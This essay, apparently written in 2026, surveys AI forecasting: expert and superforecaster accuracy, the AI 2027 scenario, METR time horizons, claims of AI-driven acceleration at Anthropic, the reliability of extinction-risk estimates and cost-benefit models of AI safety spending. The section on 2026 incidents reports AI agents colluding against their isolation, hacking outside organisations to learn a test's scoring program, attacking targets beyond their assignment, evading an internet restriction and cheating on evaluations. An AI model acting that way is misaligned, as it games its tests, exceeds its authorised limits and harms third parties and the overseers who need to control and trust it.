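Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. For each result, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. They weren't, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four.

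Specialists may also expect a lot from their own fields. Experts on climate technology predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, and in that field it made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters.

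Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the forecasters' record over two or three years is not strong evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

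The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So the superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks are a reason to discount their views on AI progress, but not direct evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are too low, since someone who misjudges when AI will win a mathematics medal may still be right that people will keep control of it. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

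Some later forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, the institute concluded from new results, including one by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents had expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do that by about 2023.

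Forecasts made a year ahead were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some forecasters had apparently ignored the existing trend because the remaining problems looked hard.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

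The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and his colleagues included many numbers so that people could check the forecast.

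In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It estimated the pace of progress on each measure and found that, overall, events had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

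Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. It had them rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion.

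The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The group's published graph of programming ability also contained an error. Progress in 2025 was 66 percent as fast as the line on the graph, but 104 percent as fast as a typical run of the underlying model. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent.

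During 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their own forecasts to later dates, as forecasters on Metaculus did for general AI. Their scenario was too fast on most measures, but if slowed to three-quarters speed, it still describes 2025 and 2026 much better than many sceptics would have.

### METR's time horizons

Forecasters who extend trends often use METR's time horizon, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR tests models on tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. Models fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. This length is measured in human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

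If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the 50 percent horizon and *k* a number that sets how steeply success falls off, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of four-hour tasks but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. A company that needed work done correctly nearly every time would find such a model much less useful than it might expect from the 16-hour figure.

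Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent models' figures by up to a fifth. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

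Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. Starting from the spring of 2026, AI would reach that length in late 2027 at the faster of those rates and around the end of 2029 at the slower one. These dates depend on the trend continuing well beyond any task METR has tested.

In 2026, METR reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which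 had cheated. METR also sometimes skips models because it doesn't have enough staff, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Any trend line extended beyond early 2026 therefore relies on lower bounds and other measures.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict the arrival of the "automated coder", the stage at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this stage from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's newer measurements, as both men now thought horizons were doubling every four months or slightly longer.

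Another reason was that Kokotajlo changed his judgement of the 80 percent time horizon an automated coder would need. He lowered it from three years to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Nobody knows the right requirement, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder.

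It therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. The uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling of the gain every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028. If uplift were only 1.04 in August 2026, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the gain would be 25 times smaller, but the automated coder would arrive only two years later, in the spring of 2030. The date depends more on the doubling time, which is based partly on employees' reports of their own productivity.

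The group's dates moved again in November, after METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding, that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. This implies that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since

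1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the stage at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

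### How much the Anthropic result can bear

When a noisy measurement shows a result that a forecaster gave less than a 4 percent chance, the forecaster should doubt the measurement as well as the forecast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Using 1.4 instead of 1.9 reduces the part due to AI to a factor of about 1.3.

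METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Other inputs, such as staff and computers for experiments, could still have contributed. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its competitors.

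Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't see most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on a small team that needed Anthropic's permission for access.

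Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true and labour were the only limit on research, progress would have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Either the employees overestimate their gains or something else, such as a shortage of computers, limits research, and probably both are true.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks the forecasters should have changed their estimates months earlier, when the companies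 were already describing how fast they were progressing, and worries that some are now overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people in the AI safety community think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

Unlike benchmark tasks, jobs often come without clear instructions or a way to check whether the answer is right. A researcher, for example, has to choose a worthwhile question, work out what a colleague meant, and notice when the original plan was a mistake.

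In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.) The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

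The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The long estimates come from converting scores on a capabilities index into hours, not from METR's measurements. METR's last measured 80 percent horizon, about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' times are for such experts, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold.

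That would be close to the estimate in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. But on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it finds that horizons seem to be about 20 times longer than on METR's. The same model could therefore handle tasks 40 to 60 times as long when they are easily checked programming tasks as when they are randomly chosen company tasks, so it may not make much sense to give an AI system a single time horizon.

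The shorter horizons are probably the better guide for employment, but the longer ones may matter more for rogue AI, since success at breaking into a computer is also easy to check.

Even large changes in expected timing have a limited effect on estimates of catastrophe. The 2026 expert panel's median estimates for 2100 were 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. Someone who accepted those medians and thought the two speeds equally likely would put the risk at 6 percent, and becoming sure of rapid progress would raise that only to 10 percent. To go much higher, they would need evidence about how AI systems behave.

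### What AI systems did in 2026

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack and the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR examined the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

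The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the earliest incident was in April and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

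The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied similar behaviour entirely in simulation. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. These percentages don't measure the rate in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on, but they suggest that a more capable model will not automatically be better at staying within its instructions.

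### A warning or a contained failure

People who fear rogue AI can point out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this behaviour. Getting a good score is a harmless goal, but it gave the agents a reason to break into another company's computers and to work together when they were supposed to be kept apart. The agents did not need a wish to dominate to do this, and Yann LeCun may be right that machines naturally have none.

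The incidents can also be interpreted more reassuringly, because the companies were testing hacking and had asked their systems to attack something. Human mistakes helped turn Anthropic's exercises into real break-ins. The known damage was tiny compared with the 50 deaths or $100 billion in the mildest forecasting question. People also stopped the systems in every case, so none of them was a rogue AI in the full sense. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the year's hacking incidents by calling for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown.

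The reassuring interpretation is right about the harm but less convincing about the fixes. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause. It later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a product is costly, so the decision is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but it also means that the earlier fixes had not solved it.

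OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which is more worrying than the damage they did, because developers can learn only from the failures they notice. A system with a more harmful goal and the ability to hide could do a lot in a week, though current systems have not shown that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down. The incidents support the claim that developers don't reliably control what AI tries to do. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises were most optimistic about that step.

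### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Suppose two people agree that such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Under Bayes' rule, each should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by three.

Someone who began at 1 percent had odds of 1 to 99. These become 3 to 99, and the new probability is

3 / (3 + 99) ≈ 0.029, or about 3 percent.

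Someone who began at 25 percent had odds of 1 to 3, which become 3 to 3, or 50 percent. Both people have reasoned correctly, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 24 percentage points to 47. In relative terms the estimates are slightly closer, since the higher one was 25 times the lower one and is now 17 times.

People also disagree about the factor of three. A sceptic might think that careless testing would lead to such break-ins in 80 percent of safe worlds and 90 percent of dangerous ones. The odds would then rise by only an eighth, taking 1 percent to 1.1 percent. A pessimist who had fully expected incidents like these would also learn little from them. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant would not have changed their estimate if testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. The median sceptic's answers imply that the same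 finding would multiply the odds by about ten.

Four independent findings, each three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, would raise a sceptic's estimate of the danger from 1 percent to 45 percent. But the incidents of 2026 were not independent. Several involved the same company within a few months, and the developers trained their systems in similar ways, so one underlying weakness could account for many of them. Tripling the odds for each incident would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

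## Whether these probabilities can be trusted

People still disagree widely after seeing the evidence about AI, largely because they started from different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who compare AI to electricity, think none of those probabilities is sound enough for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine how a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic and conclude that no one has done so.

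### Justifying a number

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk, for example, might vary by 20 percent depending on which records it uses. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

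Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from theory, as they do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. The nearest attempts start from the brain's computing power and estimate when human-level AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

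These probabilities rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Their written reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful machine might do. The economist John Maynard Keynes raised a similar objection in 1937, writing that on some matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever" (quoted in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, 2015).

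Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes an explanation to the people who would lose by it, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10 percent risk is not enough.

They accept that no forecast has a perfect set of past cases and that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. Some steps on the way to a catastrophe are less unusual than the catastrophe itself. Historians can count how often companies released a dangerous product to beat a competitor, or how often governments tightened the rules after an accident. Such records could improve some of the probabilities in a chain like Carlsmith's, but they would help much less in estimating the chance that a superintelligence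 has harmful goals.

### Why a good record may not carry over

A forecaster who can't show a method could still earn trust through a good record. Superforecasters earned theirs on questions that could be scored within months or a few years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and early events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock later helped run the 2022 tournament.

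The usual scores also hardly penalise people for exaggerating rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. When a disaster fails to happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores

(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001,

and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. A forecast of 70 percent for an election win that doesn't happen scores 0.49, so bad luck on one ordinary question outweighs thousands of exaggerated forecasts of disaster.

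Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion questions to have a 95 percent chance that the other forecaster scores better. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration by experiment.

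This goes too far. They assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about ordinary events. A test made up only of rare events would be much more sensitive. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that result had a probability of only

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent,

if the forecasts were right. Researchers could therefore catch people who habitually say 1 percent when they should say one in a million. Catching people who say 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, which is probably impractical. Even then, someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might have no special insight into AI.

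Psychologists have other reasons to expect mistakes. According to the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people normally treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. Part of the explanation may be that someone whose considered view is 0.1 percent can err upwards by many percentage points, but downwards by only a tenth of one.

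Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up too. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 percent about something that then happens, so they think unsure forecasters will choose the high end of their range. They note, however, that the best choice is strictly the average. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 2 percent should answer about 1 percent. This is also the right number to use in a decision, so it is not really a distortion, though readers may wrongly assume the forecaster considers 1 percent the most likely value.

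### Percentages and "1 in X"

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much an estimate of extinction risk can depend on how the question is asked. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample for "1 in X" answers after showing them ten examples, ranging from a coin toss to the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. The table shows the median probabilities of human extinction by 2100.

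| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. By that estimate, 1 in 15 million is too low even for asteroids and comets, let alone for all causes combined. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and picked one that sounded small. Two percent sounds small to people answering in percentages, but people who have just read about lightning strikes and future presidents need a number in the millions to express a small chance.

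The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed a fairer test that would show one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as "1 in X".

An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker than on the public, it would still lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 3 percent to 0.005 percent.

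### Predicting other people's predictions

The 2022 tournament paid bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, using a method called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters predict the median answer of another group and earn more the closer they get. If they can't see the other group's answers, their best strategy should be to work out the truth and trust that the others will do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in tests such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

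Scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts works only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI. When evidence is scarce, a forecaster may learn more about the other group's prejudices than about the risk. The median forecasts from the 2022 tournament are now public, so a participant in a future tournament could predict that superforecasters will say about 0.38 percent, adjust slightly for recent news and score well without thinking about AI.

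Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who saw a high risk from AI tended to overestimate other participants' forecasts, though they could still be right about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more in 2030, when it can check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks.

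### Deciding without a reliable number

Even if no estimate deserves much trust, governments still have to act or not act, and either choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose that a programme costs $1,000 per American (about $340 billion in total) and would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If that risk is *r*, the programme is worth

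$10 million × *r*/10

to each person, which equals $1,000 when *r* is 0.1 percent. An official who believes the programme would work but rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1 percent, even if she insists that nobody can know the number.

The example also shows how an unreliable estimate can be useful. The programme is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1 percent, so the official does not have to settle whether the risk is 0.4 or 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they rule out restrictions on AI development, which they call "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander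 also thought that governments should check whether their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high.

Replacing numbers with words wouldn't remove the confusion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described her p(doom) of 15 percent as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor put the threshold for that label about a thousand times lower. They cite this as evidence that numbers communicate badly, but without the number nobody would have noticed that they and Khan meant such different things by "optimistic".

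Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, as long as the question is clear. Forecasters on Metaculus once gave "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 a 96 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the test for parity consisted of graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

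Conditional forecasts connect these nearer events to the long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about events that should change people's estimates. Even readers who distrust every p(doom) can learn from the answers what worried and unworried people would count as evidence.

### When 1 percent and 10 percent lead to the same decision

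A risk researcher who commented on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that people care about p(doom) mainly because a higher probability would justify larger sacrifices. The researcher therefore starts by working out the probability at which a decision would change.

A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth $10,000 per person if the risk is 1 percent and $100,000 if it is 10 percent. An official who believes the lower estimate and one who believes the higher should therefore disagree about the programme only if it costs between $10,000 and $100,000 per person. Below that range both should support it, and above it both should reject it. This assumes that the programme works equally well in both cases, and it counts only people alive today.

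A decision about whether to launch a dangerous AI also has to weigh the benefits against the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone when people switch it on. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists express as a number γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

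For γ = 2, Jones's formula for a person's well-being in one year is

7 − 1/*c*,

where *c* is consumption and today's American average is 1. Well-being today is therefore 6, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. To add up future years, Jones discounts them at 2 percent a year, half of which reflects deaths from ordinary causes. Total well-being per person is then

without the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325,

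with the AI, if it is safe: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7.

Launching is worthwhile if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 exceeds 325, so the risk must be below 4.9 percent. The table shows how this limit changes with γ, and how it changes if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate.

| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
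|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In four of these six cases, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent should both launch. They should disagree only if the AI does nothing for life expectancy and γ is 2 or 3. The death rate matters so much because someone who is already rich gains far more from a second century of life than from another fortune. Bostrom's limit of 97 percent is higher still because he assumes a much larger gain in life expectancy.

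A risk below the limit may still not be worth taking, because Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting. If a year of safety research would halve a 1 percent risk, launching today would probably be a mistake. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, allows for such a pause. It also adds growth that doesn't depend on AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

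### How much to spend on safety

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that companies will build the AI anyway. Jones points out that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). He compares this risk with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output.

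His main example has a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national output on safety every year for the decade. For a 10 percent risk, the same equation gives about 40 percent of output, and below a risk of about 0.24 percent, the best amount is zero. Spending rises only two and a half times when the risk rises tenfold, because each further dollar reduces the risk by less and takes away more of what people need. Officials who put the risk at 1 percent and at 10 percent would disagree about the budget, but both should want much more than any government spends on AI safety now.

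The main weakness is that nobody has measured how much safety the money can buy. Jones tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with risks of up to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of cases and zero in the rest, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little. In January 2026, Jones told Dave Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

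Using a published p(doom) in such calculations can also mislead because the figure may already account for future efforts to reduce the risk, as one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity is lower if people would probably manage to deflect it, but that is no reason to stop preparing to do so. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to spend heavily on safety. An official who cut the safety budget because of that forecast would be removing the spending it was based on.

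### People who do not exist yet

Jones's main spending estimate includes only people alive today. If it also included a future population as large as the present one, with each newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of an average adult, the best amount to spend would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output.

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of launching AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Suppose that γ is 2 and that AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If AI does nothing for life expectancy, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and eventually to zero, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because each later generation counted adds to the gain from longer lives.

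Few people who care about future generations would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction. Jones's result depends on adding up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so a small chance of an enormous population of long-lived people can outweigh near-certain extinction. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree and says their view could justify lower limits.

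Giving weight to future lives can also push policy to the opposite extreme. If a trillion people might live after us, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, which could justify almost any sacrifice today. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that the argument would justify too much, since democratic governments can't ask the present generation for extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

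That conclusion still depends on the risk being large enough to matter to people alive today. When asked for a percentage, the public put the risk of extinction from AI at 2 percent, which makes the programme that cuts the risk by a tenth worth $20,000 per person. When asked in the other format, they put it at 1 in 30 million, which makes the programme worth about three cents per person.
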